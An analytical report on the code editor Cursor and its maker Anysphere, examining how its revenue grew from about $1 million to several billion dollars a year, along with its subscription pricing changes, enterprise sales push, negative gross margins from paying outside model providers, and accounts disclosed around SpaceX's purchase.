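# Cursor's revenue growth from $100 million to $1 billion a year

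## The revenue milestones and what they measure

Cursor is a code editor, a program software developers use to write and change code. Its AI models finish lines of code, answer questions about a project and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks. Anysphere, a San Francisco company, makes Cursor. Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger founded the company in 2022 while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Truell became chief executive.

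The founders worked on something else before turning to programming tools by mid-2022, after studying GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI coding assistant, according to Contrary Research. They thought that running as a plug-in inside other editors limited Copilot. They built their own editor by forking Visual Studio Code (VS Code), which means they copied Microsoft's open-source editor and developed the copy separately. Developers who switched found a familiar screen and could keep their keyboard shortcuts and extensions (SiliconANGLE, *Anysphere raises $900M for its AI-powered Cursor code editor*, 2025). Cursor launched publicly in April 2023.

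Cursor relied mostly on other companies' AI models. Sacra's *Cursor*, a profile by a research firm that estimates the revenue of private companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as suppliers. Anysphere trained its own specialized models for autocompletion. In October 2025 it added Composer, a model for coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands themselves to carry out a programming task over many steps. SpaceX has owned the company since August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced.

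### Annualized, recurring and booked revenue

Almost every figure for Cursor's growth is annualized revenue, also called run rate, which is recent revenue, usually from one month, scaled up to a full year.

annualized revenue = latest month's revenue × 12

A company with $1 billion in annualized revenue took in about $83 million in its latest month, but it may have taken in far less in each earlier month.

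Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a narrower measure, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force. If a developer pays $20 a month for a plan and another $15 in usage charges in one busy month, that customer adds $240 to ARR but $420 to annualized revenue, because annualizing treats the busy month as typical. The press often uses "ARR" for both. Booked revenue is what a company earned over a past period, as recorded in its accounts.

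Cursor's announcements do not make clear which measure it used. Summaries of its funding posts use the term "recurring revenue" in January 2025 and "annual recurring revenue" in June. In its November funding statement, Cursor (2025) used "annualized revenue" without giving the month or the method. The change in wording may not matter, but it would if usage charges had become a large part of the total by then, since only annualized revenue, the broader measure, includes them.

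### Who stated each figure

Anysphere published three of the milestones itself, each time while announcing that it had raised money. Cursor's August 2024 post on its first large funding round, *Series A and Magic*, mentions over 40,000 customers but no revenue. Cursor's blog index dates the next funding post to 16 January 2025. *Series B and Automating Code*, a summary of that post on the blog-tracking site Plushcap, reports that the company had passed $100 million in recurring revenue. This makes Anysphere the earliest traceable source for the $100 million. *Cursor at $100M ARR*, by Jan-Erik Asplund of Sacra, followed in February and dated the milestone to the end of 2024. Because Anysphere's figure was already public, Sacra's agreement with it is only weak support for Sacra's methods.

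Reports differ on the source of the $500 million figure. Bloomberg Law's *Anysphere, Now Valued at $9.9 Billion, Breaks AI Revenue Records* (2025) attributes it to the company, while TechCrunch's *Cursor’s Anysphere nabs $9.9B valuation, soars past $500M ARR* credits sources who spoke to Bloomberg. Plushcap's *Series C and Scale* finds the same figure in the company's own post, which confirms that the company reported it. The source of the $1 billion figure is not in doubt. It appears in the November funding statement and again in Cursor's *Past, Present, and Future*, and Fortune (2025), after speaking to Truell, dated the milestone to November.

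The other figures come from outside the company. Sacra's *Cursor at $65M ARR* estimated $65 million for November 2024, and Asplund's *Cursor at $200M ARR* estimated $200 million for March 2025. TechCrunch reported $300 million in mid-April. Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months* cites a Bloomberg report of $2 billion for February 2026. The Decoder gave $3 billion for the end of April, and Sacra estimated $4 billion for May. The starting figure of $1 million is also from outside the company, and SaaStr, a publication for founders of subscription-software companies, lists it too.

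| Date | Annualized revenue | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about $1 million | Outside estimate (Asplund) |
| November 2024 | $65 million | Outside estimate (Sacra) |
| Around January 2025 | over $100 million | Company statement, 16 January |
| March 2025 | $200 million | Outside estimate (Asplund) |
| Mid-April 2025 | $300 million | Press report (TechCrunch) |
| 5 June 2025 | over $500 million | Company statement |
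| 13 November 2025 | over $1 billion | Company statement |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Outside estimate (Sacra) |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | Press report (Bloomberg, via Sulat) |
| End of April 2026 | $3 billion | Press report (The Decoder) |
| May 2026 | $4 billion | Outside estimate (Sacra) |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Both can be right only if revenue grew by a third within about a month, after taking more than two months to grow by the previous 50%. Sacra also reports that the company was forecasting more than $6 billion by the end of 2026, which would have meant much slower growth after revenue reached $4 billion in May. The spring figures are therefore best read as a range.

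### How fast revenue doubled

Doubling times make it easier to compare milestones reached at uneven intervals. If revenue grows from *a* to *b* in *t* months at a steady percentage rate, it doubles every *t* × ln 2 / ln(*b*/*a*) months. Cursor's revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million, or 2.3 doublings, in the 4.6 months between its January and June announcements, so it doubled about every two months.

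| Period | Growth | Months taken | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 to 16 January 2025 | 100-fold | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| 16 January to 5 June 2025 | 5-fold | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 June to 13 November 2025 | 2-fold | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 13 November 2025 to February 2026 | 2-fold | about 3 | about 3 |

In June 2025 a person familiar with the company told TechCrunch that revenue had been doubling about every two months. This was accurate at the time, but growth slowed almost immediately. At the earlier pace, the $500 million of early June would have become about $3.1 billion by 13 November, three times what the company announced. Sacra's profile still includes the claim but applies it to the growth from $1 million to $500 million, where it is accurate. Based on Sacra's figures for the start and end of 2025, revenue doubled about every three and a half months on average that year.

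The slowdown after June probably isn't an effect of when the company announced its figures. Revenue may have passed $500 million some weeks before the company announced "over $500 million," but that would mean it took even longer to reach $1 billion. Fortune dates the $1 billion to November, so revenue is unlikely to have reached it much before then. The later recovery, to a doubling about every three months, is less certain because it depends on a press figure for February.

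Growth in 2024 also appears uneven in the estimates. SaaStr lists $4 million for April 2024 and $48 million for October, and Asplund puts the company at roughly $19 million when it raised money that June. On these figures, revenue doubled in under a month that spring and in about three months over the summer. But the estimates are rough and come from different sources, and a small error in any of them would change these doubling times considerably. Asplund's growth rate of about 54% a month also needs care, because it equals the single increase from $65 million to $100 million. Twelve months at that rate would have multiplied revenue by 178, while the hundredfold growth of 2024 required only 47% a month.

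### What Cursor earned in 2025

When the $1 billion figure became public, several writers dropped the word "annualized". The Decoder wrote that Cursor reportedly brought in more than $1 billion in annual revenue. *Cursor Achieved 1M to 1B in Revenue in Just Two Years* (Walker, 2025), an article for the share-registry firm Carta, used "revenue" and "ARR" for the same number. But Cursor began 2025 at about $8 million a month and reached $83 million a month only in November, so it cannot have earned $1 billion that year.

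The milestones allow a rough estimate of how much Anysphere earned over the year. The estimate is an original calculation for this report and comes from neither Anysphere nor any analyst. It assumes that revenue grew at a steady percentage rate between successive milestones. The average level of annualized revenue between *a* and *b* is then (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*), which is a little below the midpoint because revenue is closer to the lower figure for more than half the period. Multiplying this average by the length of the period in years gives the revenue earned in it. The calculation starts from $100 million on 1 January and ends with Sacra's $1.2 billion on 31 December.

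| Stretch of 2025 | Days | Annualized revenue, start to end | Average level | Revenue earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to mid-April | 104 | $100 million to $300 million | $182 million | $52 million |
| Mid-April to 5 June | 51 | $300 million to $500 million | $392 million | $55 million |
| 5 June to 13 November | 161 | $500 million to $1 billion | $721 million | $318 million |
| 13 November to 31 December | 49 | $1 billion to $1.2 billion | $1,097 million | $147 million |

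The sum is about $570 million, a little over half of the headline $1 billion. More than half of it falls between the June and November milestones, with none in between, so the total depends most on how revenue grew in those months. The total would be lower if revenue stayed near $500 million a year until the autumn and then jumped, and higher if revenue rose early.

If the milestones are right and annualized revenue never fell, Cursor's booked revenue for 2025 was between roughly $425 million and $760 million. It would be at the low end if annualized revenue stayed at its starting level until the last day of each period between milestones, and at the high end if it jumped to its final level on the first day. Steady growth from $1 billion in November to $2 billion in mid-February would put annualized revenue at the end of December at about $1.4 billion instead of $1.2 billion, which would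 add only about $15 million to revenue for the year. Cursor's filed accounts, which belong with the discussion of costs, are the proper check on these estimates.

None of this makes the $1 billion figure false. Annualized revenue measures how much revenue the company would have in a year if every month matched the latest one. For a company growing this fast, it understates the coming year's revenue, provided that customers stay. Most of Cursor's early customers paid by the month and had no obligation to stay.

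### The "fastest-growing" claim

Asplund made the most specific version of the claim in February 2025, saying that Cursor had grown from $1 million to $100 million in ARR faster than any other software-as-a-service (SaaS) company, meaning one that rents out software over the internet. Asplund estimated that Cursor had taken roughly 12 months, compared with 18 for the cloud-security company Wiz, 20 for the payroll company Deel and 24 for Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software.

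Other outlets soon gave other numbers for the same feat. Data Phoenix had 14 months, and Analytics India Magazine, citing Sacra, had 21. The disagreement is mostly about when to start the clock:

- Twelve months runs from $1 million in annualized revenue at the end of 2023 to $100 million at the end of 2024.
- Fourteen months fits a start in November 2023 and a finish in January 2025. Sacra's estimate of $65 million for November 2024, up 6,400% in a year, does imply that revenue stood at about $1 million in November 2023.
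- Twenty-one months is the time from the public launch in April 2023 to January 2025. Analytics India Magazine counts from the company's "inception", but the founders had set up Anysphere the year before.

A count from the founding in 2022 would be longer still. Only the 12- and 14-month figures are comparable to Wiz's 18 months, because Sacra also counts from $1 million. The 21-month figure has a different starting point, so it doesn't show that Wiz was faster. Counting from $1 million, Cursor was four to six months faster, a gap large enough that some error in the estimates wouldn't change the result.

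What the four companies had at the finish line was not quite the same, though. Asplund's figures for their customers at $100 million show how far apart they were:

| Company | Months from $1 million to $100 million | Customers at $100 million | Average paid per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 12 | about 360,000 | $276 |
| Wiz | 18 | about 260 | $384,000 |
| Deel | 20 | 1,800 | $55,000 |
| Ramp | 24 | 5,000 | $20,000 |

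Wiz sold to large organizations, whose contracts usually run for a year or more, so most of its $100 million was money customers had promised to pay. Cursor's revenue came mainly from individual developers on plans of $20 to $40 a month. A product like that can spread much faster because it doesn't have to go through a sales team or a procurement department, but it can also shrink much faster. The record is real, but the two companies' speeds of adoption reflect quite different kinds of sale.

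By the summer of 2025 the claim had become broader and harder to trace. Bloomberg wrote in June that by some estimates no startup had grown as fast. SiliconANGLE, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, attributed the estimate to Anysphere's own investors, who had just put in another $900 million and stood to benefit from the claim. In November, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Cursor Raises Funds at $29.3 Billion Valuation* (2025) made the more defensible claim that the company was "one of the fastest-growing startups of all time".

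The $1 billion milestone prompted new comparisons with other companies, again from inconsistent starting points. Walker found no precedent for growth from $1 million to $1 billion in two years, and dated those two years from Cursor's launch. The launch was 31 months before the $1 billion milestone; the two years fit only if counted from the end of 2023, when Cursor reached $1 million. SaaStr counted 17 months from a product launch, which would put the launch in mid-2024, although its own list shows the product earning revenue in December 2023. Sulat compared Cursor's 26 months from $1 million to $2 billion with the time other companies took to reach $1 billion, which was roughly six years for Slack, nine for Zoom and fifteen for Shopify. Those longer periods appear to be counted from each company's beginnings. Measured the same way, from the $400,000 that Anysphere raised in April 2022, Cursor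 took a little over three and a half years to reach $1 billion, which is still faster than Slack but by a smaller margin. Sulat's comparison with the data company Snowflake is more consistent because it measures both companies between the same revenue figures. Snowflake took six quarters to grow from $1 billion to $2 billion, and Cursor took about one.

Cursor soon lost its growth record among AI coding products to Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic launched in February 2025. In its funding announcement of February 2026, a year after the launch, Anthropic put Claude Code's annualized revenue at $2.5 billion. Bloomberg reported $2 billion for Cursor that month, a level Cursor had taken almost three years to reach. But Anthropic already had about $1 billion in annualized revenue when Claude Code launched, by Asplund's figures, along with existing customers and its own models to run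 the product on. Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, began with four students and bought most of its AI from other companies, including Anthropic. Cursor may therefore still have a claim to the fastest revenue growth by a new company selling subscription software.

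## Subscription plans and sales to companies

In April 2025, Anysphere's president, Oskar Schulz, told Bloomberg that almost all of Cursor's revenue still came from individuals who paid for it themselves, not from big companies (Shibu, 2025, *This AI Startup Spent $0 on Marketing*). New users could start on a free plan with 2,000 code completions a month and upgrade to Pro for $20 a month without going through a salesperson. Employers could also buy Business seats without one, at $40 per user, which added central billing and administrative controls.

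Anysphere added more expensive plans that summer. It announced Ultra, at $200 a month, on 16 June, and by early July its documentation also listed a $60 plan called Pro+. Subscribers to these plans mostly pay for more use of outside AI models. Anysphere measures that use at API prices, which are what a model developer charges other companies for each unit of text its model processes or generates. Contrary Research lists the individual plans as of December 2025, and Sacra's *Cursor expands into enterprise licensing* gives the price of a seat on Teams, the plan that replaced Business.

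| Plan at the end of 2025 | Monthly price | Price in place by | Model use included, at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby | free | April 2025 | limited |
| Pro | $20 | February 2025 | $20 |
| Pro+ | $60 | early July 2025 | $70 |
| Ultra | $200 | 16 June 2025 | $400 |
| Teams (earlier Business) | $40 per user | February 2025 | varies with the cost of requests |
| Enterprise | negotiated | December 2025 | set by contract |

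Pro subscribers who paid for a year in advance paid $16 a month, a 20% discount. Anysphere also sold Bugbot, a tool that checks proposed code changes for errors, as a separate $40 subscription.

### Subscriber numbers and the $100 million

The only subscriber count from around the time Cursor reached $100 million in annual revenue is 360,000, which Asplund published in February 2025. The date of the count is uncertain because Contrary Research gives the same number for March, and Shibu reported it in April alongside revenue of $200 million. It belongs with the $100 million because Asplund had already published it in February.

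At $20 a month, 360,000 subscribers would pay $86.4 million a year, which is $13.6 million short of $100 million. If 15% of them had $40 seats, the average would be $23 a month, or $276 a year, and the total would be about $99 million. Discounts for annual payment would lower that total, and charges for extra use would raise it. The milestone is therefore plausible for a company with this many subscribers. The $276 average exactly matches Asplund's, but this is weak confirmation because Asplund may have calculated the average by dividing revenue by subscribers.

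Those 360,000 paying users cannot explain $200 million in annual revenue, because even if all of them had held $40-a-month seats, they would have paid only $173 million a year. Either Anysphere had many more subscribers by then, or much of the money came from something other than seats. Asplund later estimated 720,000 paying users at $200 million, which would close the gap. But that is exactly twice the users for twice the revenue, so Asplund appears to have calculated the number from revenue rather than counted users.

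### The June 2025 pricing change

Until June 2025, the Pro plan included 500 requests a month to advanced models from other companies. Requests to Anthropic's Sonnet models, which were popular for programming, counted double, so a subscriber who used only Sonnet got 250. Subscribers who used up their allowance could pay for more requests or continue without limit at a slower speed, according to bdtechtube's *Cursor apologizes for unclear pricing changes that upset users* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch report. A request to a given model counted the same whether the model answered a short question or worked through a dozen files.

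On 16 June Anysphere started to measure use by what it cost. Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes* describes three changes:

- Pro now included at least $20 of model use a month at API prices, in place of the 500 requests.
- Anysphere removed the limit on tool calls, the separate actions (such as searching or editing a file) that a coding agent takes within one request.
- Subscribers got unlimited use of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

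When Cursor announced Ultra, it told users that the coming changes would make Pro "more generous". It also let existing subscribers keep the 500 requests if they preferred.

Cursor estimated that $20 covered about 225 requests to Sonnet 4, 550 to Google's Gemini or 650 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, AiNews reported. By those estimates, a Sonnet user lost 10% of the old allowance and a Gemini user gained 10%. But the estimates are for a median user, whose Sonnet requests cost about 9 cents each. Cursor's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on 5 July, was that the hardest requests cost "an order of magnitude more than simple ones".

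An example with invented prices but Cursor's tenfold ratio shows what this meant for two subscribers who both used Sonnet:

| | Simple requests, 5 cents each | Hard requests, 50 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Requests included before 16 June | 250 | 250 |
| Requests included afterwards | 400 | 40 |
| Monthly bill for 250 requests afterwards | $20 | $125 |

A coding agent reads files, makes a change, runs the program and reads the result, often many times over, and under the new plan the subscriber paid for all the text this involved. According to Cursor's figures, reported by Tessl, occasional users of agents often stayed within the plan's $20 allowance, but daily users consumed $60 to $100 a month and the heaviest users often more than $200. A daily user would therefore have had to pay three to five times the old subscription to keep working the same way, or a little less by moving to Pro+.

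Many subscribers learned this from their bills. One complained on X about a $71 charge for one day of Sonnet 4, in a post that Dataconomy reproduced. Another user started the thread *Pro Plan Rate Limit Transparency Issues* on Cursor's forum, objecting to the drop from 250 requests to 225 and to the word "unlimited", which turned out to apply only to Auto. Others mainly wanted Cursor to show how much they had used. A few benefited from the confusion, including a forum user who reported being notified by Cursor that the $20 plan had saved $200 in model charges that month.

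Truell apologized in a blog post on 4 July, and Cursor offered full refunds to anyone it had unexpectedly charged between 16 June and that day (Cursor, 2025). It later added a usage dashboard and spending alerts. It also maintained that the vast majority of Pro subscribers never used up their allowance. That may well be true, since people with surprise bills are the most likely to post on a forum. The complaints also cannot show how many subscribers left.

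The new terms let Anysphere earn more from existing subscribers. Heavy users who were willing to wait had been able to pay $20 and use the slow queue, but after 16 June they had to pay for further use, switch to Auto or buy a bigger plan. Anysphere had sold extra requests before, but under the new terms it charged for far more use. It sold the extra use to Pro subscribers at cost, so this added revenue but little profit. In September it began to move team plans to variable charges as well.

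It is unclear how much revenue the change brought in. Growth slowed after June, so any gain was too small to keep up the earlier pace. Over a longer period, spending per customer seems to have risen a great deal. The Next Web's *Cursor is raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation* (2026) puts the number of paying customers at more than 1 million in April 2026. With annualized revenue of $2 billion, that is up to $2,000 per customer, compared with $276 when annualized revenue was $100 million. Revenue had grown 20-fold, while the number of customers had grown only about threefold. Some of the increase in spending per customer may come from counting a whole company as one customer, and some from company contracts, which had become a large part of the business by then.

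Willison also saw a form of lock-in in the $200 plan. Anthropic sold Claude Code on the same terms, twenty times the use for ten times the price, and Willison expected few engineers could justify paying for both. Cursor would then keep its Ultra subscribers more easily but have more trouble attracting programmers who already paid Anthropic $200.

### From individual engineers to company contracts

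Companies wanted to buy Cursor subscriptions before Anysphere was ready to sell to them. Contrary Research reports that Anysphere at first removed the contact options for large buyers from its website. Anysphere hired its first salesperson in late 2024. In February 2025, between 4,000 and 5,000 companies reportedly asked for access, and by April Anysphere had seven salespeople. In July it hired staff from Koala, a startup that made customer-management software, to work on what large companies needed.

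Jordan Topoleski, the chief operating officer, described the approach in Upstarts Media's *Inside Cursor’s Enterprise Push, Plus $1.8T Up For Grabs In AI64 Report*, published in late 2025. Anysphere first targeted demanding engineers who also write code at home, and relied on them to bring the editor to work. As use spread inside a company, its security, finance and procurement departments asked for features of their own. Anysphere's sales staff then approached the executives, holding 300 such conversations in 90 days. Its engineers met important clients at least weekly to help them find more uses for the product.

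Cursor's enterprise contracts combine per-seat fees with usage charges. Its page for large buyers, *Develop enduring software at scale*, offers a per-seat price that includes some usage, and companies can commit in advance to buying more. Annual contracts typically run from $19,200 to $152,600, with a median of $61,400, according to Contrary Research. At the Teams price of $480 per seat a year, the median would pay for about 128 seats and the top of the range for about 318. Deals covering thousands of engineers must be well above that range.

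A few customers have described how widely Cursor spread among their employees. In a testimonial that Cursor published with its $1 billion announcement, the payments company Stripe said the number of its employees using Cursor had grown from hundreds to thousands. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said that every one of its engineers had used Cursor by February 2025. Its head of platform, Rob Witoff, told Upstarts Media that about 90% chose it over the alternatives. However, Coinbase's chief executive had given staff a week to adopt an AI coding tool and, by one insider's account, dismissed people who resisted.

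In a testimonial, Nvidia called Cursor its favourite AI service for companies and said that some 40,000 engineers were "now assisted by AI", but it did not say that all of them used Cursor. Nvidia had just invested in Anysphere.

### How large the company business became

In its November 2025 funding statement, Cursor said that enterprise revenue had grown 100-fold since the start of the year, but it did not give the starting figure, so the claim shows little about how large enterprise sales had become. Because total annualized revenue was just over $1 billion, enterprise revenue cannot have started the year much above $10 million. A start of $1 million would have made it a tenth of the business by November, and a start of $6 million would have made it more than half. Any of these starting figures would fit Schulz's remark in April that individuals supplied almost all revenue.

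According to the same statement, over 50,000 teams were customers. Contrary Research had already reported over 50,000 businesses for March 2025, but only 14,000 enterprise customers for April. Seven salespeople could hardly have negotiated 14,000 contracts, so most of these customers were probably firms that bought seats online. After SpaceX bought the company, Cursor's page for large buyers still showed "50,000+" but now called them enterprises, so the figure is a poor guide to growth.

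Upstarts Media put the number of users on team accounts at one million. That is an average of 20 for each of the 50,000 teams, so many of the teams must be small. If all one million users paid the list price of $40 a month, they would bring in $480 million a year, nearly half of the $1 billion. Large buyers usually negotiate discounts but also pay for extra use, so the actual revenue could be higher or lower.

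Cursor says on its page for large buyers that it serves 64% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A company with five users counts as much towards that share as one with thousands, and Cursor did not give the number of seats per company. Cursor also told Upstarts Media that revenue from existing customers had tripled during 2025. If that covers everyone who was paying in January, about $300 million of the $1 billion came from those customers and the rest from customers who joined during the year.

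By early 2026, outside reports attributed most of Cursor's revenue to companies. Techzine cited a March report by Bloomberg that business customers accounted for about 60%. Sacra gives the same share but attributes it to "large corporate buyers", a narrower group that excludes, for example, a five-person startup with Teams seats. HFS Research's *Make Cursor’s enterprise pivot work for you, not the other way around*, from later in 2026, attributes 75% to Fortune 500 and Global 2000 companies. The exact share from large companies remains uncertain.

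Revenue from individuals kept growing even as its share of the total fell. If businesses supplied 60% of the $2 billion in annualized revenue reported for February 2026, individuals supplied about $800 million, four times Cursor's entire annualized revenue in March 2025.

HFS Research credits much of the later growth to controls that Anysphere built in the last quarter of 2025, such as activity logs and limits on which models employees could use. This explanation is reasonable because large companies often require such controls before they approve a purchase. But Anysphere was also expanding its sales force at the time, which HFS Research says grew from a handful of enterprise sellers to hundreds of staff within a year. In February 2026 it hired Brian McCarthy, a former president of the data-security company Rubrik, to run sales. The timing alone therefore doesn't show how much of the growth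 came from the controls and how much from the larger sales force. Large accounts also covered their direct costs by April 2026, according to Sacra, while the company still lost money on individual subscribers.

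## What the revenue cost to earn

When a Pro subscriber asks one of Anthropic's models to fix a program, Cursor passes the request to Anthropic and pays API prices for it. This is an inference cost, which is the cost of running a model to answer a user. A subscriber who uses the plan's full $20 allowance leaves Cursor with nothing for card fees, servers or staff, unless Cursor has negotiated a discount. On the larger plans, a subscriber who uses the full allowance costs Cursor more than the subscription brings in.

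| Plan | Monthly price | Model use included | Left for Cursor if the subscriber uses it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Pro+ | $60 | $70 | −$10 |
| Ultra | $200 | $400 | −$200 |

These are worst cases, since Cursor says most Pro subscribers never reach their limit. Whether the plan makes money depends on how many subscribers do reach it. Suppose an occasional user costs Cursor $10 a month and a daily user of coding agents costs $80, the middle of the range Cursor gave for such users. If one subscriber in seven is a daily user, the average cost is $20, which equals the subscription price. If one in five is, the average cost is $24, and Cursor loses $4 a month per subscriber on average.

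Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product, is then minus 20%. In ordinary subscription software it is routinely 70 to 80%, according to *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025). Once a conventional software company has written its program, it spends little to serve one more customer, so its margin improves as it grows. Cursor pays again for every request, so doubling the number of subscribers doubles the loss unless the mix of light and heavy users changes. Agents shift that mix toward heavy use. Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* estimates that an agent makes 10 to 30 calls to the model per task, compared with one for a chatbot question.

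### Reports of negative margins

Dotan's article, which the venture-capital newsletter Newcomer published on 10 August 2025, cited unnamed people familiar with Cursor's figures who said its overall gross margin was negative, though it varied from week to week. The worst losses came from some individual developers whose heavy use left Cursor with large bills from Anthropic. Enterprise contracts had far better margins because they charged for use as well as seats. Cursor was in no immediate danger, with around 150 employees, about $1 billion in cash and what one source called a "single digit monthly cash burn", presumably less than $10 million a month.

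Later in 2025 the technology writer Ed Zitron reported in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* that Cursor had paid Amazon's cloud business $6.2 million in May and $12.6 million in June. He attributes the amounts to people with direct knowledge of the billing and says they are final payments after discounts. At annualized revenue of about $500 million, or $42 million a month, the payments rose from roughly 15% of revenue to 30%. That share alone would cover all of a typical software company's direct costs, and Zitron says Cursor got most of its computing from Anthropic.

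Zitron blames the increase on service tiers that Anthropic introduced on 30 May. To get priority over other customers, a company had to commit to a set volume of text per minute for one to twelve months. It also paid extra to store text for reuse, which coding agents do constantly. Zitron admits that this is a pattern and not a proven cause, and the evidence for the link is thin. Higher prices at Anthropic could have raised Cursor's Amazon bill only if Cursor bought Anthropic's models through Amazon, which resells them, or moved work there to avoid the new charges.

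Revenue was doubling about every two months. If costs had grown at the same rate, they would have risen from $6.2 million to about $8.8 million by June. The new plans of 16 June probably raised costs further, because Anysphere removed the limit on tool calls and began selling Ultra.

In April 2026, The Information reported the most precise figure for Cursor's gross margin, minus 23% for the quarter ending in January. Cursor therefore spent $1.23 on providing the product for every $1 of revenue. Its revenue milestones imply that it took in roughly $300 million that quarter, so it lost about $70 million before counting salaries in research and sales. The margin had only recently turned positive when the article appeared.

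The Information also names Cursor among the startups that count part of their inference cost as marketing. Suppose a company earns $1 and spends $1.43 on inference, including 20 cents on free users. Its gross margin is minus 43%. If it counts those 20 cents as marketing, its gross margin rises to minus 23%, but it still loses the same amount of money. This is arguably reasonable, since a free plan is a way of finding customers, but it makes Cursor's margin hard to compare with that of a company that counts all its inference as a direct cost. If Cursor's reported margin of minus 23% leaves out such spending, the full cost of serving users was more than $1.23 per dollar of revenue.

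### How much went to Anthropic

A widely repeated estimate is that Cursor was paying Anthropic $650 million a year while earning $500 million. Tech Trenches reports this alongside a gross margin of minus 30% for mid-2025, which it credits to the investment firm Foundamental. The two figures are probably the same estimate, because a margin of minus 30% on $500 million of revenue means direct costs of exactly $650 million. If all of that went to Anthropic, nothing would be left for Amazon, OpenAI or any other supplier.

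The estimate also fits badly with the cash burn Dotan reported. His source said Cursor was using up less than $10 million a month. If Cursor had paid Anthropic $650 million a year on $500 million in revenue, it would have been short $12.5 million a month. Adding June's Amazon bill brings the shortfall to about $25 million a month, before employees' pay.

Timing could explain some of the difference. Customers who pay for a year in advance provide cash long before Cursor can count it all as revenue, and a growing company that pays its suppliers a month late is paying the previous month's smaller bill. Both effects would have to be large to explain a gap this size, so $650 million is probably too high for Anthropic alone. The negative margin in mid-2025 is much better supported than that figure, since Dotan's sources reported one independently of the estimate.

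*AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a June 2026 article by 鲍 (Bao) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an employee's claim that Cursor in its early days supplied 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. That can't be right for Anthropic's total revenue in early 2025. Zitron puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $875 million or more in January, when Cursor's own revenue was about $100 million. To supply 40% of Anthropic's revenue, Cursor would have had to pay it $3.50 for every dollar Cursor earned. In June, Cursor would still have had to pay more than $3 per dollar earned. The employee may have meant some narrower part of Anthropic's sales.

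### When the losses began

Some of Cursor's defenders argue that it was not losing money on its product from the start. In the essay *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, ethanding reports that people close to Cursor said its gross margin was slightly positive for at least the first year of reselling other companies' models. On this account, margins collapsed when model developers began selling their own coding products for far less than they charged Cursor. The essay estimates that a developer using Anthropic's Claude Code paid about a fifth of what Cursor paid Anthropic for the same amount of text.

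A rival's low price limits what Cursor can charge, though it does not raise Cursor's costs. This limit would explain why Ultra offered $400 of model use for $200. The argument is weaker on dates. It depicts the minus 23% margin as a recent development, but Dotan's sources had described negative margins in August 2025, only six months after Claude Code's launch. It also includes the low price of OpenAI's GPT-5 among the pressures on Cursor, while Dotan thought the model might save the company by giving it a cheaper alternative to Anthropic.

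Cursor's own pricing is another possible explanation. Until June 2025, the Pro allowance counted requests regardless of their cost. As agents took on longer tasks, each $20 subscription became more expensive to serve, even if no supplier changed its prices. An early profit followed by losses is consistent with both explanations, and both factors may well have contributed.

### Cursor's accounts

SpaceX's plan to buy Cursor made some of Cursor's accounts public. SpaceX's May 2026 IPO prospectus summarizes the two companies' agreement to share computing power and develop models together. *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Cursor ended its fiscal year with $3.1 billion in assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and about $550 million in liabilities.

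Bao reports revenue of about $770 million for that year, which ended in January 2026, up from $32 million the year before. The article cites no filing for these numbers, but they cover fiscal years and look like figures from the company's accounts. Neither Bao nor Garfinkle gives a net loss.

The estimate of $570 million in booked revenue for 2025 covers the calendar year, but the fiscal year runs from February 2025 through January 2026. Converting the estimate to the fiscal year means subtracting revenue for January 2025, about $10 million, and adding revenue for January 2026. That January's revenue was about $120 million if annualized revenue rose steadily from $1.2 billion at the end of December to $2 billion in mid-February. The same method gives an estimate for the previous year.

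| Fiscal year ending | Estimate from the milestones | Revenue reported by Bao |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $31 million | $32 million |
| January 2026 | $680 million | $770 million |

The first pair of figures is almost identical, which supports the outside estimates of Cursor's revenue in 2024. In the second pair, the reported figure is 13% higher, but well inside the possible range of about $520 million to $900 million. The milestone estimate assumes a steady climb from June to November, so faster growth in the summer of 2025 would explain the difference. Dotan's sources said in August that annualized revenue was already well above $500 million.

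The balance sheet also gives a rough idea of total losses. The company's assets exceeded its liabilities by about $2.55 billion, and Tech Trenches says it had raised over $3 billion. This suggests it had lost at least $450 million since its founding, not counting pay in shares. Most of the loss probably came in the latest fiscal year, when the company was far larger than before. A gross margin of minus 23% for the whole year would account for about $177 million of the loss, and staff, research and other overheads would account for the rest.

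SpaceX's results since the purchase provide little information about Cursor. Verdict reported that the deal took effect on 14 August 2026, so the third quarter included only 48 days of Cursor's revenue. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) reports that the AI segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion and lists Cursor as one contributor, but gives no separate figure for it. At the $4 billion a year that Sacra estimated for May, Cursor would have brought in about $530 million in 48 days, about a tenth of the increase. Most of the segment's growth therefore came from other sources, such as renting out computing power.

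### Composer and the loss of OpenAI

In August 2025, MBI Deep Dives' *Cursor's Conundrum* quoted the investor Chris Paik on why Cursor could not easily fix its cost problem. Cursor did not control the quality or price of the best models. If it switched to weaker models, demanding users would leave, and if it kept the best ones at a flat price, its heaviest users would cost it more and more.

Cursor used its own models for autocompletion because suggestions had to appear within 200 to 300 milliseconds, Truell said in an interview. Other Cursor models supported outside models. For a large change, an outside model would sketch the edit and a Cursor model would turn the sketch into thousands of lines of code. Cursor still paid for the outside model, which did the hard part.

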